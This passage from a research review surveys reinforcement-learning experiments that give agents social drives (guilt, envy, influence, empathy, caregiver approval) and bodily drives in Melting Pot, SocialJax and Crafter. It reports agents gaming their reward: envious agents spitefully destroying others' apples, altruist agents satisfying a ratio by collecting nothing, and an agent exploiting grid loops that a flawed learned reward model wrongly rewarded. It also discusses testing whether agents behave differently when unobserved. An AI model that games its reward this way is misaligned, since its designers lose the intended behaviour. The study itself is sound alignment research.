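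In Clean Up, by contrast, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random. When Agapiou and colleagues repeated the comparison on version 2.0, with three training runs per substrate, the prosocial agents again did worse overall but best in Clean Up, Prisoner's Dilemma, two versions of Commons Harvest and, this time, Stag Hunt. The reversal in Stag Hunt is a reason not to read much into any single game's result. Agapiou and colleagues did not tune each algorithm carefully, and they present their scores as a rough guide.

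A drive that adds up everyone's reward is hard to learn from. In a sixteen-player game, most of an agent's reward comes from the actions of the fifteen others, so it has difficulty learning which of its own actions helped. It also receives reward when it does nothing. And if all its training partners have the same drive, it never has to learn how to respond to an exploiter. Training it among selfish partners as well might help without any change to the drive.

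The bots earned more on average when they played with prosocial agents, so some of the lost score does not reflect a lack of sympathy. The bots did not earn more in the chemistry and cooking games, where the prosocial agents had not learned the task and so made poor partners.

A sum of rewards also doesn't depend on who receives them. An apple for a player that has already eaten fifty counts as much as one for a player that has eaten none. In the game Chicken, prosocial agents made the bots' rewards much higher on average but slightly less equal, probably because only some of the bots found a prosocial agent to exploit.

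### Sharing part of the reward

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, tried drives between selfishness and full sharing. In their reward exchange, each of n agents keeps a fraction s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Agent i therefore learns from

U(i) = s·r(i) + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · (sum of the others' rewards)

What matters is how much another player's apple is worth to the agent compared with one of its own. In a seven-player game, keeping a quarter of the reward makes another player's apple worth half as much. In SocialJax's version of Clean Up, this ratio had a large effect:

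| Worth of another's apple | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |

The standard deviations at 0.5 and 0.75 were 340 and 410, so the exact peak is uncertain, but partial sharing clearly beat both extremes. This fits the idea that agents learn more easily when their reward reflects some of the effect of their own actions. In Gift Refinement, however, where tokens gain value when players pass them to one another, full sharing earned 505 and a ratio of 0.75 earned only 342, so experimenters can't assume that a weight that works well in one game will work in another.

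Guo and colleagues also tried social value orientation, a drive that rewards the agent for reaching a target ratio between the others' rewards and its own. In the Harvest games, agents with an altruistic target sometimes left so many apples for others that the total harvest fell, and in extreme cases they picked none. The formula may explain this, because the ratio rises when the others get more or when the agent gets less. An agent can therefore satisfy the drive by collecting fewer apples, even if no one else benefits.

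### The 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a public competition that attracted over 600 participants in more than 100 teams. It used Clean Up, Prisoner's Dilemma, a game about land called Territory: Rooms, and a game about crops called Allelopathic Harvest. In the first phase, 73 teams submitted agents for 22 public scenarios and could inspect the bots' code. In the second, which lasted ten days, teams could adjust their agents after seeing scores on 12 hidden scenarios. Finally, 23 teams each chose up to three entries to face all 51 hidden scenarios, with 80 episodes per entry. Eight of the 23 teams beat the best baseline from Melting Pot 2.0.

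However, high-scoring agents were not necessarily cooperative. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the results using labels for the social abilities each scenario demands. They used a statistical model to infer each entry's abilities from where it succeeded and failed. They found that the top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that demanded no prosocial ability, and that some lower-scoring entries had stronger cooperative abilities.

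The winning team used a hard-coded policy tailored to particular games. Tešić and colleagues suspect that it and perhaps other teams targeted scenarios where cooperation brought little advantage. A hard-coded policy needs no reward function, so an entry could rank first without any drive. An experimenter should therefore compare agents with and without the drive on each scenario separately, and give the most weight to scenarios where helping means giving up some reward.

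### Faster games and newer partners

Melting Pot is slow for experiments that need many runs. Guo and colleagues timed it on a machine with one Nvidia A100 graphics processor and 14 processor cores, where one copy of the game Clean Up ran at 2,700 steps per second. SocialJax recreates nine games, mostly from Melting Pot, in JAX, a Python library that can run thousands of copies of a game at once on a graphics processor. One copy of its Clean Up runs at only 1,100 steps per second, but 4,096 copies together reach about 610,000. These speeds are for agents that act at random. With learning included, SocialJax runs Clean Up about 50 to 140 times faster than Melting Pot does.

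A billion training steps of Coins take less than 3 hours in SocialJax, compared with about 150 hours in Melting Pot with one standard training library and 1,300 with another. On one machine, the 400 runs needed to detect a small effect would take 50 days in SocialJax and nearly seven years in Melting Pot with the faster library. Shorter runs would save time, but DeepMind's agents trained for a billion steps each, and many still learned little.

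SocialJax's agents receive a grid of numbers instead of a picture, so they have less to learn about vision. This also makes SocialJax a weaker test of a drive that depends on recognising a partner. Its main benchmark results come from agents that trained together. An experimenter who wants unfamiliar partners would have to train them, though SocialJax's speed makes this much easier. Guo and colleagues did mix cooperative and selfish agents to check that the games were real dilemmas. In the open version of Harvest, a single selfish agent was enough to severely reduce the others' returns.

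Researchers were still using the original Melting Pot in 2025. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025), for instance, trained agents on six of its games, including Clean Up and Stag Hunt. Another line of work replaces the small learning agents with language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) covers a 2024 contest in which such agents had to work out what counted as cooperation in an unfamiliar setting. Language-model agents are richer partners, but they have already learned from human text, so they are poor subjects for testing an innate drive.

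### Partners with needs

Most of Melting Pot's bots follow policies but have no bodily needs. A free rider in Clean Up eats because training rewarded it for eating, and going without food doesn't affect its body. An experimenter can give an agent a drive that responds to the bot's reward, as the prosocial agents' drive did, but not one that responds to the bot's hunger, because the bot has no hunger level to measure.

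In Fruit Market, each player has a hunger meter that refills when it eats, and it loses a lot of stamina if the meter runs out. Apple farmers are better at harvesting apples but get more reward from bananas, and the reverse is true of banana farmers, so both gain from trade. A homeostatic hunger drive could use the meter directly. A sympathy drive might affect the prices an agent offers a hungry customer.

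The other is Daycare, a game for a parent and a child. The child can eat only one of two kinds of fruit and can't reach fruit on trees. The parent can reach everything but can't see which kind the child likes, so the child has to show the parent. After 200 steps without food, the child has a tantrum and leaves the game for 100 steps, during which the parent gets no reward from eating. Both players can always see how long it is since the child last ate.

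Daycare is probably the suite's best starting point for a sympathy test, but the parent already has a selfish reason to help. To remove that reason, the experimenter would need to let the parent enjoy its food during the child's tantrums. They could then compare parents with and without a sympathy drive. The held-out bots include a child that points persistently at what it wants and a more independent one that moves on after a few failures, so the experimenter could also check whether the parent helps only when pestered. *CoDreamer* (2024) trained communicating agents on Daycare, but it gave both players the sum of their rewards and left out the held-out scenarios, so its results don't show whether a sympathy drive would make the parent help.

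### Known individuals and unnoticed harm

Some scenarios reward an agent for remembering who did what. In Boat Race, six players pair up for eight races across a river, and in one scenario only one of the five bots rows properly. The focal agent can try different partners or watch the other boats, then stay with the good rower. In Pure Coordination, by contrast, all the players look the same. In Allelopathic Harvest, players take on the colour of the berries they last planted, which shows what they did recently rather than who they are.

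No friendship or grudge carries over from one episode to the next, so in a 1,000-step episode, a partner has fewer than 1,000 steps to punish a theft. Some bots don't keep track of individuals even within an episode. In the first version of Chicken, one kind of bot cooperates until another player defects against it, then tries to defect against everyone it meets. An agent that depends on the approval of particular individuals would learn little from such partners.

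Because agents have a narrow field of view, they can harm others unnoticed. In Commons Harvest, an agent can eat the last apple in a patch while nobody is looking, and the patch never grows back. The other players lose future food and may not learn who took it. But they never owned the apples, and they can't tell theft from bad luck. To run the buried-food test, the experimenter would have to add private stores and partners that check them. Melting Pot's modular design should make this feasible, and the experimenter could also add a doll that looks like a partner.

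The bots may interfere with a test of whether an agent behaves differently when unobserved. The Python code that switches a bot's behaviour can respond to events anywhere in the game, including ones the bot could not have seen. If a bot retaliates for a theft it did not see, the agent may learn that it always gets caught. The experimenter would have to restrict those triggers to what each bot can see before running the test.

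## What happened when social drives were installed?

Between 2018 and 2021, DeepMind researchers and their collaborators gave learning agents social motives such as envy, guilt and a drive to influence others. They mostly used two games, Clean Up and Harvest, and Melting Pot later included versions of both. Other groups have since moved to smaller worlds, where it is easier to see why an agent helps.

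In Harvest, as in Melting Pot's Commons Harvest, apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby. An eaten apple has a 5 per cent chance per step of growing back if three or more apples are nearby, 2 per cent if there are two, 0.5 per cent if there is one and no chance if there are none. Five players each get a reward of 1 for every apple they eat over 1,000 steps. In both games, players can also punish each other with a beam that takes 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's.

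In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) measured how agents without a social drive behave in these games. In Harvest, the group earned about 400 in total, the score it gets when everyone eats as fast as possible. In Clean Up, it earned nothing because the river starts too dirty for apples to grow and nobody cleaned it.

### Envy and guilt

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a motive from behavioural economics, the dislike of unequal rewards. Agent i learns from

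u(i) = r(i) − α/(N−1) · Σ max(e(j) − e(i), 0) − β/(N−1) · Σ max(e(i) − e(j), 0)

Here r(i) is the agent's own reward from apples and fines, N is the number of players, and each sum runs over the other players. Two players rarely eat on the same step, so the formula compares running totals of recent reward, e, in which older rewards count for less. The α term, which Hughes and colleagues loosely call envy, penalises the agent for being behind, and the β term, guilt, penalises it for being ahead. They got the best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

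Suppose an envious agent has a recent total of 6, one player has 10 and the other three have 4 each. Envy subtracts 5/4 × 4 = 5 from the agent's reward at every step. The agent can end this penalty by giving up 1 to fine the leader, which pushes the leader's total far below its own. A guilty agent with 10, among four players with 6 each, loses only 0.05/4 × 16 = 0.2 per step, and can reduce that by eating less or by helping the others to eat.

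In Clean Up, groups of five guilty agents earned far more than groups of selfish agents, and two of the five cleaned the river consistently. Envy did not help there, because fining a free rider doesn't clean the river. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent among five kept the orchard alive by fining the others when they ate too much. The group lost a large part of its extra harvest to these fines.

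Hughes and colleagues also delayed the guilt and envy signals, and the benefit disappeared. The drives seem to work by penalising greed immediately, long before the agent could connect it with an empty orchard.

A smaller test is closer to what an alignment researcher would want. Two players sat in separate rooms and could affect each other only by pressing buttons, so neither could return a favour. Selfish agents never pressed the buttons. Guilty agents sometimes gave away their own apples and got nothing in return. Envious agents pressed a button that removed the richer player's apples, although they gained nothing by it. Envy had protected the orchard in Harvest, but with no orchard to protect, it produced only spite. A researcher who looked only at Harvest would have missed this.

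The simulator gave every agent the others' recent earnings, which is privileged state. Hughes and colleagues also admit that guilty agents are "quite exploitable", and guilt produced cooperation only when the whole group had it. The formula also doesn't measure harm directly. An agent that eats the last apple in a patch is penalized for being ahead of the others, but not for depriving them of future apples.

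### Influence over others

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a social drive that did not need to know other agents' rewards. They rewarded an agent, k, for changing what the others do:

r(k) = α · (task reward) + β · Σ KL[ p(a(j) | a(k)) ‖ p(a(j)) ]

The first probability inside the brackets describes what partner j will do given what agent k just did. The second averages over everything k might have done. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two differ. Suppose the agent moves half the time and waits half the time, and its partner turns left with probability 0.9 after a move and 0.1 after a wait. The average is 0.5, and the agent's influence is about 0.37 nats whether it moves or waits. If the partner ignores the agent, the agent's influence is zero.

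With the influence reward, groups earned more in both games than selfish agents did. They also beat a control group whose members could see everyone's actions but got no influence reward. In one Clean Up run, the influencer moved only when it was going for an apple, and its partner learned to treat movement as a sign of an apple outside its own view. When Jaques and colleagues added a channel for messages, the agents most influenced by messages tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Clean Up and 0.34 in Harvest. This suggests the messages were useful to the listener.

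At first, the reward code read the partner's probabilities directly from the partner's network. In a later version, each agent learned to predict the others by watching them, and received influence reward only for partners in view. This version still beat the best earlier group scores, 275 in Clean Up and 750 in Harvest, which had come from inequity aversion. The agents still had some outside help, because they received everyone's latest actions, including those of agents they could not see.

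Influencing others is very different from sympathizing with them, though. An agent can change a partner's behaviour by blocking its path as well as by pointing out an apple, and Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might influence others without cooperating. They expect agents to send honest messages because, over repeated meetings, others would stop listening to a liar, but they note that this may fail when agents meet only once. They report no trial of one-time meetings.

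### Target ratios, evolved drives and public punishment

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the version of social value orientation that SocialJax later tried. The agent has a target angle θ* and learns from

U(i) = r(i) − w · |θ* − θ|, where θ = arctan(others' average reward / own reward)

A selfish agent has a target angle of 0°, one that wants equal shares has 45°, and an altruist has 90°. If an agent earns 4 while the others average 1, the angle is 14°, so an equal-shares agent is 31° off target. The angle doesn't measure whether anybody has enough, so this agent would be exactly on target if everyone earned 1 or if everyone earned 100.

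McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode. They used Clean Up and HarvestPatch, a form of Harvest with separate patches of apples. Average group returns were as follows:

| Population | HarvestPatch | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| All selfish (0°) | 588 | −10 |
| All equal-shares (45°) | 666 | 1 |
| All altruists (90°) | 1,553 | 564 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |

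A drive for equal shares made hardly any difference in Clean Up. The altruists did much better, but a small part of each population collected most of the reward, which McKee and colleagues had not expected. They had chosen the weight w by testing it on all-altruist populations, so the comparison somewhat favours them. This makes the mixed populations' lead in Clean Up more impressive, even with a standard deviation of 561.

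Each agent's randomly drawn partners changed constantly but always came from the same 30. McKee and colleagues report that agents from mixed populations learned more general policies. Three years later, *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) still described the link between diverse preferences and success with new partners as "under-explored".

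Wang and colleagues, who had measured the selfish baseline, let simulated evolution write the drive instead. Each agent learned from the task reward plus the output of a tiny neural network:

r(i) = task reward + v · max(0, W·f + b)

The input f lists how much each of the five players has recently earned. The numbers v, W and b stay fixed while the agent learns, so they are innate to the agent. On a slower timescale, evolution copies the networks that did well and slightly mutates them.

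When each agent had its own reward network and evolution favoured the agents that earned most, the drives evolved to be selfish, and Wang and colleagues saw no improvement in Clean Up. Cooperation appeared when they matched cooperators with cooperators. It also appeared with random matching if all five players shared one reward network and evolution selected networks by the group's total reward. The shared network did about as well as the hand-written inequity aversion.

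The evolved drives differed between games. In Clean Up, a drive that made other players' rewards rewarding was enough, while Harvest needed two large terms with opposite signs, perhaps to restrain players who overate. The designer therefore doesn't have to write the formula but must still decide what to select for. Since everyone in a game shared the same drive, evolution didn't select for drives that could withstand a selfish player who lacked it. Wang and colleagues gave the networks perfect knowledge of everyone's rewards and suggested replacing it with something like a visible smile or frown.

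Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, used punishment as the signal. Their agents could observe every act of punishment in the group, but not each other's rewards. Each agent trained a classifier to sort behaviour into approved and disapproved, and had a built-in motive to punish whatever the group punished. In effect, the reward was

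r = task reward + a bonus for punishing in line with the group

Social norms emerged, and Vinitsky and colleagues studied when these norms helped the group. The drive favours any rule that the group enforces, whether or not the rule is helpful. It also does little to prevent hidden harm, because agents learn from punishment and an offence that nobody notices goes unpunished.

### Seeing a partner's hunger and sharing it

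In all these games, an agent's cooperation could have several causes. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) built worlds simple enough to separate two of them, which they call cognitive empathy (knowing that a partner is hungry) and affective empathy (having a reward that depends on the partner's hunger).

The simplest world imitates an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food, and the other, the Partner, has none and cannot act. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. High energy has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to Low at each step, and it then stays Low until the agent eats. At each step the Possessor either eats, which sets its own energy to High, or passes the food, which sets the Partner's energy to High. The episode ends if either agent stays Low for ten steps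 in a row.

Yoshida and Man removed the task reward altogether and compared four kinds of Possessor, with 20 runs of each:

| Version | Sees Partner's energy? | Partner's energy in the reward? | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passes food |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Rarely passes food |
| Affective | No | Yes | Passes food often, needed or not |
| Full | Yes | Yes | Passes food mostly when the Partner is Low |

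The coupled versions use the drive from the first section, D = D(self) + 0.5·D(partner). When the Partner starves, the Possessor's reward changes but its own energy does not.

A worked example shows why seeing the Partner's state was not enough. In this world D is −ln 0.95, about 0.05, when energy is High, and −ln 0.05, about 3.00, when it is Low. Suppose the Possessor is High, the Partner is Low and β = 1. Eating earns no reward. Passing the food carries a 10 per cent risk that the Possessor's own energy drops by the next step, an expected loss of 0.29. An uncoupled Possessor therefore does better by eating, however much it knows about the Partner. For a coupled Possessor, passing also earns half of 2.94, for a net gain of about 1.18.

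The affective agent's reward depended on the Partner's energy, which it could not see, so it learned to hand over food at a high rate. In these experiments, coupling the agent's reward to the Partner's energy motivated it to help, and letting it see that energy improved the timing of its help.

The episode ended if the Partner starved, but this didn't give a selfish Possessor a reason to prevent it, probably because of the reward formula. A homeostatic drive rewards only movement towards the set point, so an agent that is already well fed expects future rewards that add up to roughly zero and loses almost nothing when the episode ends. If the agent had earned points for each meal instead, the same world could easily have produced Possessors that helped for selfish reasons.

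Yoshida and Man then added movement. In a row of five squares, the food lay at the right end and the Partner was stuck at the left, so the Possessor had to carry food across. In a two-dimensional field, both agents could gather food, eat it and pass it. An agent whose energy fell below −0.7 could not move until its partner fed it, and occasional accidents dropped a healthy agent to that level. As before, agents without coupling did not learn to help in either world, whether or not they could see their partner's energy. In one run with coupling in the field, an agent fetched food for its immobile partner, which then started moving again.

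In the field, the prospect of being rescued later gave a selfish agent almost no incentive to rescue its partner. Each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that far away is worth almost nothing. These runs therefore didn't test whether a selfish agent with a longer horizon would learn to trade favours.

The results fit Byrnes's claim that understanding does not by itself produce empathy. But they only weakly test Millidge's opposing view, because the cognitive version received its own energy and its partner's as separate inputs, so the two were unlikely to be confused.

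The Possessor also lost very little reward by helping. If its energy dropped after it passed the food, it could eat at the next step and recover nearly all of the loss. Yoshida and Man tried only one weight, 0.5. Varying both the weight and the reward lost by helping would show when a coupled agent stops giving.

### Reading hunger from expressions

The 2024 drive took the partner's true energy directly from the simulator. In their 2025 paper, Yoshida and Man replaced this with something closer to recognition, in which each agent shows an "expression", a list of five numbers that a fixed random network computes from its energy. Both agents have the same network, much as members of one species share facial reactions.

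The Possessor knows its own energy and its own expression, so it can train a decoder to get from the second to the first. It then applies the decoder to the Partner's expression and puts the result into its reward:

D = D(self) + 0.5 · (decoded energy of the Partner)²

In the row of five squares, the set point is 0 and an agent dies if its energy leaves the range from −1 to 1. Yoshida and Man measured how many steps both agents survived, averaged over 20 runs, with 95 per cent confidence intervals:

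| Version | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sees expression, no coupling | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Sees decoded energy, no coupling | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Sees expression, with coupling | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Sees decoded energy, with coupling | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

Energy falls by 0.003 per step, so a Partner that starts at the set point and never eats lasts about 333 steps. The uncoupled agents' scores are all close to 333, so they gave the Partner practically nothing. With coupling and a trained decoder, the pair survived six to eight times as long.

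The right-hand column shows the results with an untrained decoder, which turns expressions into meaningless numbers. Many coupled agents still kept their partners alive for a long time. Yoshida and Man did not expect this and say it needs more analysis. It may be that even a random decoder's output changes with the Partner's energy, and that feeding the Partner sometimes pushes the output towards zero. If so, the agent was adjusting an arbitrary number and the Partner benefited by luck, which we could not distinguish from sympathy by survival time alone.

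The results also depend on the agents sharing the same expression network. The decoder would misread a partner with a different network, much as we would misread a person who smiled when in pain. Yoshida and Man did not test such a partner. Their agents also had no way to stop receiving the Partner's expression, so they could not look away instead of helping. There was nothing to steal, so the only harm a Possessor could do was to withhold food.

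### A caregiver who leaves

People keep many of the values their parents rewarded, long after the parents have stopped rewarding them. An ordinary reinforcement learner does not. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, gave an agent an inner model of its caregiver's approval, with the reward

U = R(world) + P·R(caregiver) + (1 − P)·R(inner model)

P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards. While P is 1, a neural network learns to predict the caregiver's rewards from the current state and action. Once the caregiver leaves, the network's predictions become the reward. The designer fixes the liking for approval and the rule for internalising it in advance, and the caregiver determines which actions earn approval.

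The agents' first task was to reach a green square on a 5 by 5 grid. The caregiver gave a reward of 0.4 for success, and each step forward carried a penalty of 0.045. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver left. The ordinary agent soon stopped going to the square, because only the step penalty remained, while the agent with the inner model kept going. It could also keep learning on its own. After training with one obstacle, it adapted to grids with five and did about as well as an agent that still received the real caregiver's rewards.

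In the social version, a boulder blocked another player's way to the green square. The caregiver rewarded the agent when the other player arrived, so the agent had to pick up the boulder and move it. The caregiver left again, this time after 2,400 episodes. Only the agent with the inner model kept helping, including in layouts it had not seen before.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's inner model, like the predictor that Byrnes suggests for absent friends, gets no further training after the caregiver leaves, so it never learns that approval has ended. This also means its mistakes are never corrected. When they trained the model on a twelfth of the data, the agent's inner reward rose but the agent reached the goal less often, because it had found loops on the grid that the model wrongly rewarded.

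The inner model had to recognise success from the grid itself, although a 5 by 5 grid is easy to read. The player who needed help was a script that always walked towards its goal, so the agent was never tested with someone new. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a caregiver who praised the agent for moving the boulder might teach it to care about boulders. Adding a boulder that is in nobody's way would test this. Because the caregiver was absent, the experiment is the nearest thing in the literature to a test of unobserved behaviour, but the agent could only help or do nothing, so it provides little evidence about harm.

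### Group order without a social motive

Even a drive with no social content can organise a group. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, gave each agent the empowerment drive, so each sought control over its own future. The effects of other agents' actions count as noise. If each agent controls a single quantity, their formula reduces to

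E = ½ ln(1 + S/(N + I))

S is the strength of the agent's own effect, N is sensor noise and I is interference from other agents. With S = 8 and N = 1, an agent alone has an empowerment of 1.10 nats. Interference of I = 7 cuts that to 0.35 nats.

Shah and colleagues first linked the tips of two pendulums with an elastic tendon. Each agent could turn only its own pendulum and sought control over its angle. If one was much stronger, it swung upright and stayed there, and the tendon held the weaker one down. If they were about equally strong, both could end up upright. Neither agent had any preference about the other, though the outcomes resemble domination and cooperation.

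They also simulated a flock of 125 agents in which each agent tended to turn towards its neighbours' heading. Without the drive, the whole flock soon flew the same way. With it, the agents resisted this loss of control and split into two streams moving in opposite directions. Group structure like this does not necessarily come from a social drive.

The empowerment drive becomes social if an agent maximises another agent's empowerment. When the right-hand pendulum did this for the left-hand one, the left could get upright even when it was too weak to do so alone. When 99 members of a flock of 100 served one leader, they aligned with each other and the leader flew against them, gaining freedom of movement at the expense of theirs. This kind of help may not always be welcome, since a starving agent has no use for more control over its heading.

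None of these agents learned anything. Shah and colleagues computed empowerment from the exact equations of motion, the most complete kind of privileged state, and the agents followed the empowerment gradient. The results show how the drive makes an agent behave when it knows its world perfectly, and a learner with a rough model might behave differently.

### Strangers and hidden harm

The studies differ in how much the simulator told the reward function, but the partners were nearly always familiar or very simple:

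| Study | How the reward got information about others | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Read their rewards | The agents it trained with |
| Jaques and colleagues | Read their policies, later predicted their actions | The agents it trained with |
| Wang and colleagues | Read their rewards | Others from a population of 50 |
| McKee and colleagues | Read their rewards | Others from a population of 30 |
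| Vinitsky and colleagues | Received all punishments, learned to classify behaviour | Other learning agents |
| Yoshida and Man, 2024 | Read the partner's energy | A passive partner, or a copy of itself |
| Yoshida and Man, 2025 | Decoded the partner's expression | A passive partner with the same expressions |
| Rong and Kleiman-Weiner | Learned to predict a caregiver's reward | One scripted player |
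| Shah and colleagues | Computed from the equations of motion | Other agents with known dynamics |

The experiments are good evidence that a reward term that depends on others can change what small agents do, often by a lot. Several drives also did things their names would not suggest. "Inequity aversion", for example, led agents to destroy a neighbour's apples. The experiments don't show whether any of these agents cared about its partner in a way that would survive a change of partner or circumstances.

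The best evidence on how agents behave among strangers comes from Melting Pot's Commons Harvest, where agents that shared all rewards lost their advantage among unfamiliar bots. Nobody has published a comparable test of guilt, influence or homeostatic coupling. There is even less evidence on unobserved harm, since none of these studies reports giving an agent repeated chances to hurt its partner unseen and checking whether its restraint lasted.

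An experimenter could give the Partner a new expression network after training, or add a food store that the Possessor can raid from behind a wall. Neither experiment would need much computing. Yoshida and Man's environment, a row of five squares, takes a million training steps per run, so at 100,000 steps per second, 400 runs would finish in a little over an hour.

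## Can survival games such as Crafter and NetHack test bodily drives and curiosity?

Survival games are natural places to test hunger, thirst and curiosity, because the agent has to find food and water in a large world it has never seen. In Yoshida and Man's row of five squares, the agent also has to feed itself, but there is nothing to discover. Most survival games have a single player, which makes them less useful for testing social drives, although Craftax now has multi-agent versions and Neural MMO puts 128 agents into one world.

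### Life in Crafter

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a two-dimensional game that simplifies the rules of Minecraft. Each episode takes place on a new map of 64 by 64 squares, with grassland, forests, lakes, mountains and caves. The agent sees a small picture of the nine by seven squares around it, with its supplies and bodily levels shown underneath. It has 17 actions, such as moving, sleeping, placing a stone and making a sword.

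The agent's body has four levels: health, food, water and energy. The last three fall over time. The agent restores food by killing a cow or growing a plant, water by drinking from a lake, and energy by sleeping. If food, water or energy reaches zero, health starts to fall. Monsters also reduce health, and lava kills the agent. More zombies appear at night, so the agent needs a safe place to sleep. An episode ends when health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps.

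Crafter's default reward comes mainly from 22 achievements, which range from collecting wood to mining a diamond. Each earns 1 point only the first time the agent completes it in an episode, so eating a second cow earns no point. The agent also loses 0.1 for each health point lost and gains 0.1 for each one recovered. This health term is the homeostatic formula with a set point of 9 and β = 0.1. An experimenter who wants hunger to be the only motive has to remove both the achievement points and the health term.

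### Replacing the points with bodily drives

Crafter supplies the agent's levels as numbers alongside each picture, so a short wrapper can compute a new reward from them:

```
LEVELS = ("health", "food", "drink", "energy")

def distance(levels, set_point=9):
    return sum(set_point - levels[name] for name in LEVELS)

def drive_reward(before, after):
    return distance(before) - distance(after)
```

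All four levels stop at 9, so the agent can't overshoot.

The rewards can fail to penalize death. If the agent dies at step T and the episode ends, its discounted rewards add up to exactly what it would have received by living forever at its final distance, D(T). If the experimenter leaves health out of the list, an agent that eats, drinks, sleeps and then walks into lava dies at a distance of zero, so it does as well as an agent that stays perfectly fed forever.

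Including health in the distance only partly solves the problem. The same well-fed agent now has a distance of 9 when it dies, because its health is zero. But an agent that stays alive with every level at 6 has a distance of 12, so death still counts as the better outcome. The experimenter can fix this by treating death as if all four levels had fallen to zero, which gives a distance of 36.

Making death so costly can produce an agent that hides beside a lake and explores nothing. Suppose the agent starts with full levels and loses a point of food every 30 steps. If it sits by the water, it can drink and sleep, but it starves to death after about 360 steps. If it goes looking for cows, it has a 10 per cent chance of dying almost immediately and otherwise stays well fed. The expected losses are roughly as follows:

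| γ | Loss from sitting and starving | Loss from hunting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 0.999 | 26.6 | 3.6 |

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the agent does slightly better by sitting still until it starves, but at γ = 0.999 it does better by hunting. An experimenter who saw only the first agent might conclude that its hunger drive was too weak, when the discount factor caused it to sit still.

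Hafner designed Crafter with a related problem in mind. In many earlier games, a player could survive by doing nothing, so agents could satisfy an intrinsic drive trivially. In Crafter, hunger and zombies kill a player that does nothing, but this danger only affects the choices of an agent that looks far enough ahead.

### Scores in 2021 and since

Hafner gave each learning agent a million steps and measured how often it unlocked each achievement. The Crafter score is a geometric mean of these success rates, which gives extra credit for hard achievements that the agent manages only occasionally. The table shows the score beside two of the success rates that matter most for bodily drives:

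| Player | Trained on | Score | Episodes with a drink | Episodes with a cow eaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | 50.5% | 92.0% | 89.0% |
| DreamerV2 | Task reward | 10.0% | 80.0% | 17.1% |
| PPO | Task reward | 4.6% | 30.3% | 12.0% |
| Rainbow | Task reward | 4.3% | 24.0% | 26.1% |
| Plan2Explore | Curiosity | 2.1% | 48.7% | 0.7% |
| RND | Curiosity | 2.0% | 52.1% | 0.9% |
| Random actions | – | 1.6% | 9.3% | 0.4% |

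DreamerV2 learns a model of the world and plans with it, while PPO and Rainbow learn without one. The two curious agents received no task reward, yet they drank in about half their episodes, more often than PPO. We can therefore attribute drinking to a thirst drive only if the agent drinks more than one driven by curiosity alone. Eating cows is a better test, because the curious agents hardly ever did it.

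These scores have since been surpassed. In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) rebuilt Crafter as Craftax-Classic, using JAX, the library that SocialJax also uses. A PPO agent trained there for a billion steps earned about 90 per cent of the maximum reward, and the training took under an hour on one graphics processor. The result isn't directly comparable with those from 2021, because this agent had a thousand times more experience and received the map as numbers instead of a picture. But the result does show that an ordinary learner can master nearly everything in Crafter.

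Eating a plant remained rare even then. To eat one, the agent has to plant a sapling, protect it from animals and monsters, and come back hundreds of steps later. When Hafner trained DreamerV2 for 50 million steps, it sometimes built plantations and defended them. This task would be a good test of whether a hunger drive leads an agent to store food in advance or only to chase the nearest cow.

### A larger world in Craftax

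The main Craftax game keeps Crafter's survival rules and adds ideas from NetHack. It has nine floors, 65 achievements and 19 kinds of creature, along with armour, spells and bows. The effect of each potion colour changes from one episode to the next, so an agent can't learn a fixed preference for red potions and has to find out what they do each time.

A successful game takes tens of thousands of steps, and an episode can last up to 100,000. In their experiments on choosing training levels, Matthews and colleagues used a discount factor of γ = 0.99, which gave their agents a much shorter effective horizon of 100 steps. The agents mastered most of the basic achievements but made no progress on the hardest ones. By late 2025, the best agent that Al Omari and colleagues cited averaged 18 per cent of the maximum reward.

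Agents also tended to stay out of the dungeons. In early trials, every achievement was worth 1 point, and agents learned not to go downstairs because they usually died quickly there. Matthews and colleagues then made the harder achievements worth up to 8 points. An agent with only bodily drives would have even less reason to go down, since it can find food, water and a place to sleep on the surface. To test hunger over a larger area, the experimenter has to make food run out.

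### Watching a hungry agent forage

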